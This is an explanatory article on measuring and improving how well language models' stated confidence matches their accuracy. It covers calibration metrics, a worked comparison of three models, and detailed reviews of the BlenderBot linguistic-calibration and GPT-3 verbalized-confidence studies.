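# Teaching language models to state how confident they are, and counting the errors they make with high confidence

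## What a confidence score is and how it is checked against the truth

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one. Chatbots such as ChatGPT answer questions this way, and some of their answers are false. Since a false answer can read as smoothly as a true one, researchers have looked for ways to attach to each answer a sign of how likely it is to be right. The sign may be a hedge ("I'm not sure, but..."), a number ("90%") or a probability that the researcher reads from inside the model. Calibration is how closely such signs match how often the answers are right.

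*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) explains why calibration matters in practice by comparing two models that are each right 90% of the time. If one model is less confident on the answers it gets wrong, a user knows which answers to check. If the other is equally confident in every answer, its confidence doesn't help the user find the errors. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also checked the public technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them, though they offer this as an illustration, not a complete survey.

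### Wording, written numbers and token probability

"It's Canberra" and "I think it might be Canberra" make the same claim, but a reader will trust them differently. An answer's linguistic confidence is how sure its wording sounds. *A Survey of Language Model Confidence Estimation and Calibration* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives "I don't know", "most probably" and "Obviously" as examples. To measure linguistic confidence, a human reader or a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) has to translate the wording into a level of certainty, and that translation can also be wrong.

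Verbalized confidence is a probability or a confidence level that the model writes next to its answer. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) give "61%" and "medium" as examples in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. Words must be converted to numbers before they can be used in a formula, and Lin and colleagues convert "medium" to 0.5, the midpoint of the range it covers. The model generates its stated confidence as text, like the rest of its output, so it need not agree with the model's internal probabilities.

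Those internal probabilities are the remaining candidate. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer:

$$p(y \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it, and $T$ is the answer's length in tokens. The model computes token probabilities whether or not anyone asks for them. But chatbot users normally see only the text, so these probabilities are mostly useful to researchers and software with access to the model's internals.

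Token probability measures only how likely one particular string of words is. Lin and colleagues point out that if a claim has many paraphrases, each may have a low probability even when the claim is settled. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) illustrates this with the question "What is the capital of France?" Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. That model is uncertain about the capital. Now suppose it gives "Paris" 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The numbers are the same, but the claim that Paris is the capital now has a probability of 0.9. Anyone who sees only the 0.5 cannot tell which situation holds. Token probability therefore mixes doubt about the claim with doubt about how to phrase it, and the second kind is harmless. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023) traces such variation to ordinary features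 of language use, such as the choice between synonyms.

An answer's length also distorts its score. If ten tokens each have a probability of 0.9, the product of their probabilities is about 0.35, so a long answer looks doubtful merely because it is long. For an answer of $T$ tokens, researchers often correct for this by taking the $T$-th root of the product, which brings the ten-token answer back to 0.9. Kuhn and colleagues note that this correction relies on the assumption that long answers are on average no more uncertain than short ones, which is roughly true only in some cases.

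To get around the phrasing problem, Kuhn and colleagues sample several answers to a question, group those that mean the same thing and add up the probabilities within each group. Lin and colleagues accept that summing over paraphrases is sometimes feasible, but say that a complex claim has too many paraphrases and that they are too hard to delimit. Another way is to append a true-or-false question to the model's answer and read off the probability of the token "True". The wording of the answer is then fixed, and the model predicts only whether it is true.

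A statement that a model "is well calibrated" is incomplete unless the reader knows which signal the researchers measured. Studies have reached different conclusions about whether written confidence or token probability is better, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that the result can depend on how the comparison is measured, even when the answers stay the same.

### Calibration and the size of the gap

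Checking confidence scores requires a score for each question and a judgment of whether the answer is right. That judgment is easy to make for arithmetic or multiple-choice questions, but much harder for long prose that is partly true and partly false.

A model is calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives confidence $p$, a share $p$ is right:

$$\Pr(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence}=p)=p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

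If a model gives 200 answers a confidence of 80%, about 160 of them should be right. Confidence is checked over groups of answers, so a single wrong answer at 80% does not show that the score was wrong. A model is overconfident when its stated confidence is higher than the share of answers it gets right, and underconfident when it is lower. The same model can be overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others.

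Real data seldom contain many answers with exactly the same score. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins, for example 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on. For each bin $B_m$ they compute the share of right answers, $\text{acc}(B_m)$, and the average confidence, $\text{conf}(B_m)$. Plotting accuracy (vertical) against confidence (horizontal) gives the calibration curve, also known as a reliability diagram. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it. (Geng and colleagues have the two sides the wrong way round in their survey, which may confuse anyone who starts there.)

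Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the curve into one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin counting in proportion to its size:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$N$ is the number of answers and $M$ is the number of bins. The usual convention of equal-width bins comes from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which took the measure from a 2015 paper by Naeini and colleagues.

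Because ECE is an average, a small group of very bad scores can disappear in it. Suppose 95 of 100 answers fall into bins with no gap at all, and the other five carry 100% confidence although only two of them are right. The gap in that bin is 0.6, but it adds only 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 to the ECE. Maximum calibration error (MCE), which Guo and colleagues also credit to Naeini's paper, is the gap in the worst bin:

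$$\text{MCE}=\max_{m}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

In this case it is 0.6. The catch is that the figure now rests on five answers.

Lin and colleagues put an equal number of answers in each bin and call the resulting average gap the mean absolute deviation (MAD), so their figures are not directly comparable with an ECE from equal-width bins. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, criticize the usual binning for relying on ad hoc decisions. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, show that even a perfectly calibrated model gets an ECE above zero on a finite sample, so small differences in ECE deserve little weight.

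### The Brier score and what makes a score proper

The Brier score, which dates from 1950 and has its origin in weather forecasting, needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Lin and colleagues report the same quantity under the name MSE, for mean squared error.

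Its main attraction is that misreporting does not pay. Suppose an answer has a chance $q$ of being right and the model gives it confidence $p$. With probability $q$ the penalty is $(1-p)^2$, and with probability $1-q$ it is $p^2$. The expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The term $q(1-q)$ does not depend on what the model reports, and $(p-q)^2$ is zero only if $p=q$, so the model scores best when it reports the true chance.

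Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. One is the plain distance between $p$ and the outcome, without the square. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the expected penalty is $0.7(1-p)+0.3p = 0.7-0.4p$, which keeps falling as $p$ rises. Reporting the true 70% gives an average penalty of 0.42 and reporting 100% gives only 0.30, so training a model on this score would teach it to claim certainty about anything more likely right than wrong.

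A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the probability the forecaster actually believes, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) lists the Brier score as strictly proper. It treats scores as penalties, while *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats them as rewards to maximize, which only reverses the inequality in the definition. Different proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with infinite data (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025).

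The theory also assumes that a forecaster can report any number between 0 and 1, but a language model that writes "80%" is choosing from a limited set of tokens. *ConfTuner* (2025), a paper on training models to state their confidence, therefore adapts the definition so that the rule must favour the token closest to the true chance. For a chance of 0.667, the best output is 67%.

### Three models with the same accuracy

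Suppose three models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 70 right. They differ only in the confidence they give.

Model A gives 90% confidence on every question. Its ECE is 0.20, the gap between its confidence of 0.90 and its accuracy of 0.70. Its Brier score is 0.25, the average of 0.01 for each right answer and 0.81 for each wrong one. Model B gives 70% every time, which equals its accuracy, so its ECE is zero. Model C gives 95% on 60 questions and gets 57 of them right, then gives 32.5% on the other 40 and gets 13 right. Its confidence matches its accuracy in both groups, so its ECE is also zero.

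| Model | Confidence | ECE | MCE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on all 100 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| B | 70% on all 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| C | 95% on 60, 32.5% on 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.116 | 0.86 |

Models B and C are both perfectly calibrated, but only C helps a user decide which answers to check, because B's confidence scores don't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A low ECE is easy to obtain. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that giving every answer a confidence score equal to the overall accuracy on the data set pushes ECE toward zero.

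AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures what Model B lacks. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr(p_{\text{right}}>p_{\text{wrong}})+\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p_{\text{right}}=p_{\text{wrong}})$$

A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means perfect separation. For Models A and B every pair is a tie, so both score 0.5. Model C's 70 right and 30 wrong answers form 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,539 of them, and 522 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives (1,539 + 261)/2,100, or about 0.86. How ties are counted matters because a model that writes round numbers produces many of them.

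AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If Model C gave 99% instead of 95%, and 80% instead of 32.5%, its AUROC would stay at 0.86, but its ECE would rise from 0 to 0.21, slightly worse than Model A's. Its Brier score would be 0.207, almost the same as Model B's 0.21, although the two models would have opposite faults. The inflated Model C would rank its answers well but overstate its chance of being right on all of them, while Model B states its average accuracy correctly but doesn't rank its answers at all.

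A decomposition that Waghmare and Ziegel describe makes it possible to see which fault lies behind a given Brier score:

$$\text{Brier}=\text{miscalibration}-\text{discrimination}+\text{uncertainty}$$

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy and is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for all three models. Model A's score is 0.04 − 0 + 0.21, Model B's is 0 − 0 + 0.21, and Model C's is 0 − 0.094 + 0.21. Replacing every 90% with 70% would correct Model A's overconfidence and turn it into Model B, but its discrimination would stay at 0 because a constant score carries no information about individual answers.

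Some real models behave like Model A. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models of 3 to 9 billion parameters trained to follow instructions report near-maximum confidence when simply asked for a percentage, whether their answer is right or wrong.

A high-confidence error is a wrong answer whose confidence is at or above a chosen threshold, or whose wording expresses certainty. With the threshold at 90%, Model A makes 30 such errors, Model B none and Model C three. Researchers differ in which total they divide such counts by to get a rate. Model B makes none because its confidence never reaches 90%. Model C's three errors are consistent with good calibration, since a model that is right on exactly 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence is wrong on the other 5%. Research on classifiers, before chatbots, already distinguished high-confidence errors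 from poor calibration. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) calibrated every classifier before searching for its high-confidence errors, so that the errors it found would not simply result from poor calibration.

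## Mielke et al.: a chatbot that says when it is unsure

In *Linguistic calibration through metacognition*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) tried to make the confidence a chatbot expresses match its chance of being right. They wanted it to still answer every question, but to start with something like "I'm not sure, but..." when the answer was probably wrong. The final version appeared in 2022 as *Reducing Conversational Agents' Overconfidence Through Linguistic Calibration*.

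A chatbot might sound sure of false answers for two reasons. The model might contain no signal that distinguishes the questions it gets right from the ones it gets wrong, or it might contain one that doesn't affect the wording. In the second case, a researcher can read the signal out of the model and use it to choose the wording. Mielke and colleagues tried to do this.

### The chatbot, the questions and the labels

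BlenderBot is a family of chatbots for casual conversation, trained on 1.5 billion examples from the discussion site Reddit. Mielke and colleagues used a version with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training). Other versions answered factual questions somewhat better, but this one was the most realistic case because human raters had found it the most engaging. Its standard settings force every reply to be at least 20 tokens long. This rules out a bare "I don't know", so the chatbot tends to express doubt with replies like "I don't know, but I know that...".

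The questions came from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with lists of accepted answers. TriviaQA also supplies documents for looking up answers, but the researchers removed them, so BlenderBot had to rely on what it had learned in training.

Crowdworkers then rated each reply's confidence and correctness. The confidence scale had three levels: the reply admits not knowing, expresses uncertainty or answers confidently. The correctness scale had four: no answer or an absurd one, an ordinary wrong answer, a right answer with false additions, and a right answer without them. Replies that ignored the question got a separate off-topic label. For the analysis, the researchers merged the four correctness levels into right and wrong.

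In this experiment, an overconfident error is a reply that people labelled both confident and wrong. "Confident" mostly means that the reply contains no hedge. Among short word sequences that predict the labels, "I'm not" and "but I" were the strongest signs of an unconfident reply, while replies that began with "It" tended to be labelled confident. The labels have no probabilities attached, so researchers can measure how often the confident replies are right but can't compute an expected calibration error for the wording itself.

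Merging the correctness levels hides some errors, because a right answer with false additions counts as right. In the validation set of about 1,800 replies, 1.9% were of this kind and 3.8% were right without additions, so a third of the "right" replies also contained a falsehood. Most of the wrong replies were absurd, unrelated or gave no answer. These made up about 74% of all replies, while ordinary wrong answers made up 21%.

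Three people labelled each reply in the validation and test sets. All three agreed on whether the reply was right in 94.35% of cases, but they agreed on its level of confidence in only 43.6%. At least two agreed on confidence in 97.6%. Mielke and colleagues used the majority label and dropped replies without one. They attribute much of the disagreement to the two lower levels of confidence, since "I don't know, but I know that..." fits both. That is plausible, but the agreement figures cover all the confidence labels together, so they don't show how often the labellers agreed on the distinction the main result depends on, between confident replies and the rest.

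They also give an example of how the labels can be wrong. Asked for the name of the tool used to sharpen a knife, BlenderBot replied that it is called a whetstone. All three annotators labelled this reply as uncertain, although it expresses no doubt. Two of them also marked it wrong, because the accepted answer was "steel".

Training required labels for tens of thousands of replies, too many for people to provide. To label correctness, the researchers used a program that checks whether a reply contains any accepted answer. Of the replies it marked correct, people agreed on 85%, and it found 91% of the replies that people considered correct. To label confidence, they trained a classifier on 2,000 labelled replies, starting from BERT, a small language model often used to classify text. Of the replies it marked confident, people agreed on 90%, and it found 97% of the replies that people considered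 confident. It had trouble telling the two lower confidence levels apart, as did the annotators. The main results below are based on human labels.

### How BlenderBot did before any changes

BlenderBot answered 4.8% of the test questions correctly. The classifier labeled 29.45% of BlenderBot's replies as confident, and only about 14% of those were correct.

So the wording was badly overconfident, but a confident reply was still about ten times as likely to be right as any other reply. In the final test of 3,793 questions, people labelled 1,062 replies as confident, and 13.7% of those, or about 146, were right. Overall accuracy was 4.8%, or about 182 right replies, which leaves about 36 right replies (1.3%) among the 2,731 that did not sound confident.

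This is partly because hedged replies often contained no answer. When asked how many Von Trapp children there were in *The Sound of Music*, BlenderBot replied that it was not sure, but that the film was based on a novel by James Fenimore Cooper. Such a reply cannot be right, whatever information the model has stored about the film.

The preprint also shows how much the chatbot's apparent confidence depends on settings unrelated to its knowledge. When Mielke and colleagues removed the 20-token minimum and a rule against repeating phrases, the share of replies the classifier labeled confident rose from 29% to 75%, while accuracy rose only from 5.0% to 6.4%. With the standard settings, a larger version with 9.4 billion parameters was right 8.5% of the time and sounded confident about as often as the smaller one. Anyone comparing how confident two chatbots sound would have to check such settings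 first.

### Predicting whether an answer is right

The method uses a calibrator to estimate the chance that a reply is right, and a modified BlenderBot to rewrite the reply at a chosen level of confidence.

The calibrator is a small neural network that takes as input BlenderBot's hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes while its encoder processes the question and its decoder generates the reply. It transforms each list, keeps the largest value in each position and turns the result into a probability that the reply is right. Mielke and colleagues trained it on 50,000 TriviaQA questions with BlenderBot's replies, using the program's right-or-wrong labels.

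On the test set, the calibrator had a small ECE of 0.018 over 20 bins. The researchers compared each bin's accuracy with the bin's midpoint, though ECE usually uses the bin's average prediction. Because the bins are 0.05 wide, the midpoint can differ from that average by as much as 0.025, which is more than the reported error.

A constant estimate of 4.8% for every reply would also have an ECE of about zero, like Model B's constant 70%, so the average negative log-likelihood is more informative. It is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the calibrator gave to the actual outcome (right or wrong). Like the Brier score, it is strictly proper, and lower is better. The calibrator scored 0.165, while giving every reply the same 4.8% would score about 0.19, so the calibrator's estimates contain some information about individual replies, though not much.

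Its estimates were also nearly always low. It rated only 28 test replies as more likely right than wrong. Its highest estimate, 78.2%, went to a correct reply that the pancreas produces insulin. It gave 73.2% to an incorrect reply that Darth Vader's son is Anakin Skywalker.

### Changing the tone without changing the answer

To control the wording, Mielke and colleagues trained BlenderBot in two stages to respond to control tokens, special markers in the input that specify one of the three levels of confidence.

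For the first stage, Mielke et al. took 25,000 TriviaQA questions and BlenderBot's original replies, and used the BERT classifier to label how confident each reply sounded. The training input was the question plus the matching control token, and the target was the original reply. They threw out all wrong and off-topic replies, which at an accuracy of about 5% leaves little more than a thousand examples. They repeated some of these so that the mix of confidence levels matched the validation set, and mixed in BlenderBot's original conversational training so that it could still chat.

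The resulting model changed its tone on request, but it often changed its answer too. When asked for confident wording, it correctly answered only 56.81% of the questions that BlenderBot had originally got right.

The second stage was meant to prevent this. The input also contained BlenderBot's original reply and another control token, meaning "same answer" or "different answer", and the model was trained to produce the first-stage model's reply. The researchers labelled a pair of replies "same" if both were right and "different" if only one was. They discarded pairs in which both were wrong, because two wrong replies can differ in too many ways. When using the trained model, they always set the token to "same". With confident wording, 88.46% of the originally right answers now stayed right.

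This method never trained the model to preserve a wrong answer, and 95% of the answers are wrong. In one example the researchers picked to illustrate the method, BlenderBot originally described the frogmouth, which is a bird, as an amphisbaenian (a kind of legless reptile) that lives in fresh water. The modified version appropriately expressed uncertainty, but it also changed the claim, writing that it thought the frogmouth was a freshwater fish.

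The token controlled tone well. People judged 96.27% of replies to be confident when the token was set to confident, and about 99% to be unconfident when it was set to either of the lower levels.

### More accurate confident answers, and far fewer of them

The researchers still had to decide how high the calibrator's estimate must be before the chatbot may sound confident. They tried cut-offs in steps of 0.025 on 1,000 test questions and kept those that gave the highest accuracy among confident replies. They left these questions out of the final test. The chosen cut-offs were 0.375 for confident wording and zero between the lower levels. Because of the zero cut-off, the system never requested "admits not knowing", although people gave that label to 12% of its replies.

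With a cut-off of 0.375, the chatbot can state as plain fact an answer that the calibrator rates as more likely wrong than right. The cut-off is also unreliable, because only about 2% of replies in the final test were confident, and at that rate the choice would have depended on about 20 confident replies among the 1,000 questions.

For the final test, three people had labelled BlenderBot's original replies and the modified version's replies at each of the three levels. This made it possible to compare the full system with versions that request the same level every time:

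| System | Share of replies that sound confident | Share of those that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot | 28.0% | 13.7% |
| Calibrator chooses the level | 1.9% | 38.9% |
| Always "expresses uncertainty" | 0.7% | 22.2% |
| Always "admits not knowing" | 0.8% | 19.4% |
| Always "answers confidently" | 96.5% | 7.9% |

Accuracy among confident replies nearly tripled, from 13.7% to 38.9%, while the number of confident replies fell from 1,062 to 72. Overall accuracy went from 4.8% to 5.1%, which Mielke and colleagues found was not a significant difference. This fits their aim, which was to change how the chatbot expresses confidence, not how often it answers correctly. Off-topic replies fell from 91 to 7.

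The improvement is too large to be luck, but the new system's accuracy when it is confident remains uncertain. Of its 72 confident replies, 44 were still wrong and 28 were right, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 28% to 50%. The apparent size of the improvement also depends on whether one divides the confident errors by confident replies, by all questions or by all errors.

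The always-hedge baseline, which uses no calibrator and requests uncertainty every time, raised accuracy among confident replies to 22.2%. These are the few replies in which the hedge failed to appear. The published percentages imply that there were 27 of them, six of which were right. Mielke and colleagues report that the calibrator's 38.9% is significantly better, with a p-value below one in a million from a paired permutation test. It is hard to see how so few replies could support this. Treating the baseline's 6 of 27 and the calibrator's 28 of 72 as independent samples gives a p-value above 0.1. So the data show clearly that the full system's confident replies are more accurate than the original BlenderBot's, but they are much weaker evidence that those replies are more accurate than the always-hedge baseline's.

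Those leftovers also occur in the full system. Up to 27 of its 72 confident replies may come from questions where the calibrator's output called for a hedge but the chatbot didn't hedge.

Another drawback of the new system is that it sounds confident in far fewer of its right replies, which accuracy among confident replies does not measure. The original BlenderBot sounded confident in about 146 of its 182 right replies (80%). The new system did so in 28 of about 193 (15%) and hedged the rest like its wrong ones. If we treat the wording as a two-valued score (confident or not), its AUROC falls from about 0.77 to about 0.57, so by this measure the original wording separated right from wrong replies better.

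Mielke and colleagues call the drop in confident replies a necessary side effect when overall accuracy is so low. This is partly true, because a chatbot with 193 right answers cannot give 1,000 confident answers and have most of them right. But the size of the drop also depends on how they chose the cut-off. They maximized accuracy among confident replies, which does not penalize hedging a right answer, so a chatbot that gave only one confident reply would get a perfect score if that reply happened to be right.

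### Whether the calibrator reads the model or the question

The preprint's title refers to metacognition, which in psychology means thinking about one's own thinking, and the question in both versions is whether chatbots "know" what they do not know. In this system, the chatbot itself contributes little to that judgment. The calibrator estimates the chance that an answer is right, and the control token conveys the result to the modified BlenderBot, which only does the phrasing. BlenderBot will phrase anything confidently if given the confident token. It replied to the *Sound of Music* question with that token that "There were eight Von Trapp children, including Sally Hemings, Sally Field, and Johnny Depp."

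Still, the calibrator takes its input from BlenderBot's hidden states, so its success might show that they contain information about what BlenderBot knows. Mielke and colleagues tested this by training other calibrators on less information:

| Input to the calibrator | ECE (20 bins) | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder states | 0.0176 | 0.1650 |
| Decoder states only | 0.0145 | 0.1628 |
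| Encoder states only (the question) | 0.0061 | 0.1802 |
| Words only, read by a separate BERT model | 0.0156 | 0.1635 |

Mielke et al. conclude that a calibrator given only the question predicts correctness almost as reliably as one given the full input, and its ECE is even better. On log-likelihood, however, it improves on a constant guess, which scores about 0.19, by only about half as much as the full calibrator does. So the reply, or BlenderBot's processing of it, does help predict correctness.

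The BERT result fits the idea of self-knowledge less well. BERT is a different model with different training data and no access to BlenderBot's hidden states, yet it predicted BlenderBot's errors as well as the full calibrator did. Mielke and colleagues suggest that some kinds of question, such as those asking "who" or "which", are hard for BlenderBot, and that BERT can learn this from the words. They still argue that the full calibrator uses more interesting information from inside the model, because the 28 replies it rated most highly share no obvious surface pattern. This is weak evidence, because BERT could learn a pattern that people don't see.

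Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, turn this worry into a general criticism of research on predicting a model's errors. A predictor can use information about the question, such as its subject or its form, or information about the model, such as whether it has stored the relevant fact. Only the second kind deserves the name of self-awareness. If a model is good at science and poor at history, a predictor can do well just by recognizing history questions. Seo and colleagues therefore propose to subtract what a predictor can achieve from the question side alone:

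$$A(s_M)\approx A(s_Q,s_M)-A(s_Q)$$

Here $A$ is the predictor's performance, $s_Q$ is the information about the question and $s_M$ is the information about the model. The formula is an approximation because it assumes that the two contributions add. With it, they find that existing methods rely heavily on information about the question. If we use BERT as the predictor without access to the model, the same subtraction leaves no performance to attribute to BlenderBot's hidden states. This comparison is rough, because BERT also has some knowledge of the world that may help it spot false answers.

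Testing the predictor on a different kind of question is a better way to tell the two apart, because shortcuts learned from one set of questions should fail on another. Mielke and colleagues trained and tested their calibrators only on TriviaQA. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) also trained on TriviaQA but then tested on other questions. For six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, they recorded the hidden state at the end of each question, before the model began its answer. They averaged these states separately for questions the model went on to answer correctly and questions it got wrong, and used the difference between the averages to score new questions. For comparison, they trained predictors on a numerical summary of the question from an unrelated model.

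On TriviaQA the outside predictor was slightly better, much like BERT. On other factual questions the hidden states were better predictors. Their AUROC was 5 to 18 points higher than the best alternative's for questions about which country a city is in, and 10 to 22 points higher for the birth years of notable people. So these larger models seem to contain some information about their own chances of answering correctly that the question alone doesn't provide. But neither approach predicted success well on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also found a strong correlation between models answering "I don't know" without being instructed to and low scores from their hidden states.

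This makes the general idea behind the experiment more credible than the experiment's own comparisons do, though it doesn't show that BlenderBot had such information. Whether the calibrator detects missing knowledge or hard questions makes little difference when hedging replies to trivia questions, but it matters a good deal for a chatbot that has to answer new kinds of questions.

Mielke and colleagues left it to future work to train the chatbot itself to express the right level of confidence without a calibrator or control tokens. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) found that most modern models still convey their uncertainty poorly through hedges, though carefully designed prompts made their hedges competitive with other ways of estimating confidence.

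## Lin et al.: GPT-3 trained to state its own chance of being right

Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters, to state its own confidence, whereas Mielke and colleagues had used a separate calibrator to decide how sure BlenderBot should sound. Given a question and GPT-3's answer, the trained model wrote its confidence as ordinary text, so nobody had to read its token probabilities.

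The paper appeared in 2022 in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and Lin and colleagues believed it was the first to show a model expressing calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in natural language. In 2020, the writer Gwern Branwen had prompted GPT-3 to state its uncertainty about simple trivia questions, but the prompt included examples of the same kind of question. Lin and colleagues set a harder test by training GPT-3 to state its confidence on one kind of question and checking whether that confidence still matched its accuracy on other kinds.

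Lin et al. give practical reasons for having a model state its confidence in words. This works for any model that outputs text, including models that use outside tools and have no usable probability for their final output. A user without technical knowledge can also ask for the confidence in any form, such as a scale from 1 to 5.

### The arithmetic questions

Lin and colleagues wrote CalibratedMath, a test suite in which a program generates questions and answers for 21 arithmetic tasks. Each task has one or more sub-tasks, which differ in number of digits and number format ("1000" or "1,000"). Some sub-tasks are much harder for GPT-3 than others, so a model can't do well by giving every answer the same confidence.

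| Group | Tasks | Sub-tasks | Example questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add-subtract | 7 | 109 | What is 109 − 3? What comes next: 4, 14, 24, 34...? |
| Multiply-divide | 8 | 71 | What is 515 mod 8? What is 25% of 1024? |
| Multi-answer | 6 | 16 | Name any prime number smaller than 100? |

In the main experiment, they trained GPT-3 on Add-subtract and tested it on the other two groups.

Lin et al. chose arithmetic because what is difficult for GPT-3 differs from what is difficult for people. GPT-3 beat most people on a computer security quiz but was much worse than they are at questions like 2 × 3 × 7. A model that copied the confidence people express about such questions would therefore be badly overconfident. Smaller models were unsuitable for this test because they got so many answers wrong that a confidence of 0% on everything would have been reasonably well calibrated.

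### One label for a whole sub-task

Supervised training requires an example of the right output for every input, but a confidence score has no obvious right output, because a single answer is only right or wrong. If every right answer were labeled "100%" and every wrong one "0%", GPT-3 would learn to write "100%" for anything more likely right than wrong, because it wrote its confidence by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. A model trained on the plain distance between confidence and outcome would do the same.

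Lin and colleagues instead used GPT-3's accuracy on the whole sub-task. For each sub-task $T$ they generated 100 questions, let GPT-3 answer them, and computed the share of right answers:

$$\hat{p}_T=\frac{\text{right answers in } T}{\text{questions sampled from } T}$$

This percentage, rounded down to a whole number, became the label for all 100 questions. If GPT-3 got 61 of them right, it learned to write "61%" after each of the 100 answers, including the 39 wrong ones.

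Such a label can be far off for an individual question. Lin and colleagues point out that "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low confidence, because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong. Wrong answers can also get a high confidence, which matters more for counting high-confidence errors. One of their slides shows the question "What is 23 − 22?" with the right answer and a label of 91%. About 9% of the answers in that sub-task must be wrong, and they have the same label. With a threshold of 90%, each is a high-confidence error that the model is trained to make. Like Model C's three errors, these errors are compatible with perfect calibration.

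In a second version, the model wrote one of five words instead of a number. Each word stood for a range 20 percentage points wide, and the researchers converted it to the range's midpoint: 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. They first tried "lowest", "low", "medium", "high" and "highest", but the names "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom" worked very slightly better, so they used those throughout. Because GPT-3 learned these names in training as arbitrary codes, the results don't show whether it can use the ordinary meaning of a word like "high".

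The training set had roughly 10,000 examples, but Lin and colleagues stopped training after about 2,700. The labels don't distinguish right from wrong answers within a sub-task, so further training could erase the model's ability to do so. In their example, GPT-3 gets one of a sub-task's two questions right, and both have the label 50%. A model that wrote 100% for the right answer and 0% for the wrong one would have a perfect score, but further training would push both numbers toward 50%. The researchers therefore tracked the error on individual answers in the training set and stopped when it no longer fell.

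In all experiments they kept GPT-3's original answers and scored only the confidence. A better score could not come from better arithmetic.

### Results on new kinds of question

Lin and colleagues compared the written numbers with three other sources of confidence. The answer logit is the normalized probability GPT-3 assigns to the tokens of its answer, and it needs no training. The indirect logit is the probability of the token "True" after a true-or-false question about the answer. They fine-tuned GPT-3 for this on the same sample of questions, but they could use the actual outcome, right or wrong, as the label because the output is already a probability. The constant baseline gives every answer the same confidence, chosen to minimize MSE on the training set.

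MSE (the Brier score) and MAD (the average calibration gap) are both in percentage terms, and lower is better:

| Source of confidence | Multi-answer MSE | Multi-answer MAD | Multiply-divide MSE | Multiply-divide MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized numbers (fine-tuned) | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Constant baseline | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| Indirect logit (fine-tuned) | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
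| Answer logit (no training) | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |

The constant baseline makes the other rows easier to interpret. If it gives confidence $c$ to every answer and the accuracy is $a$, its MAD is $|c-a|$ and its MSE is $(c-a)^2+a(1-a)$, by the same algebra that makes the Brier score proper. Solving for $a$ and $c$ shows that GPT-3's average accuracy was about 26% on Add-subtract, 58% on Multi-answer and 18% on Multiply-divide. A constant equal to the test set's own accuracy would have an MSE of $a(1-a)$, which is about 24.4 on Multi-answer and 14.6 on Multiply-divide. Choosing this constant requires already knowing the accuracy, but its MSE is a useful reference point because a method that scores below it gains more from telling right answers from wrong ones than it loses through miscalibration.

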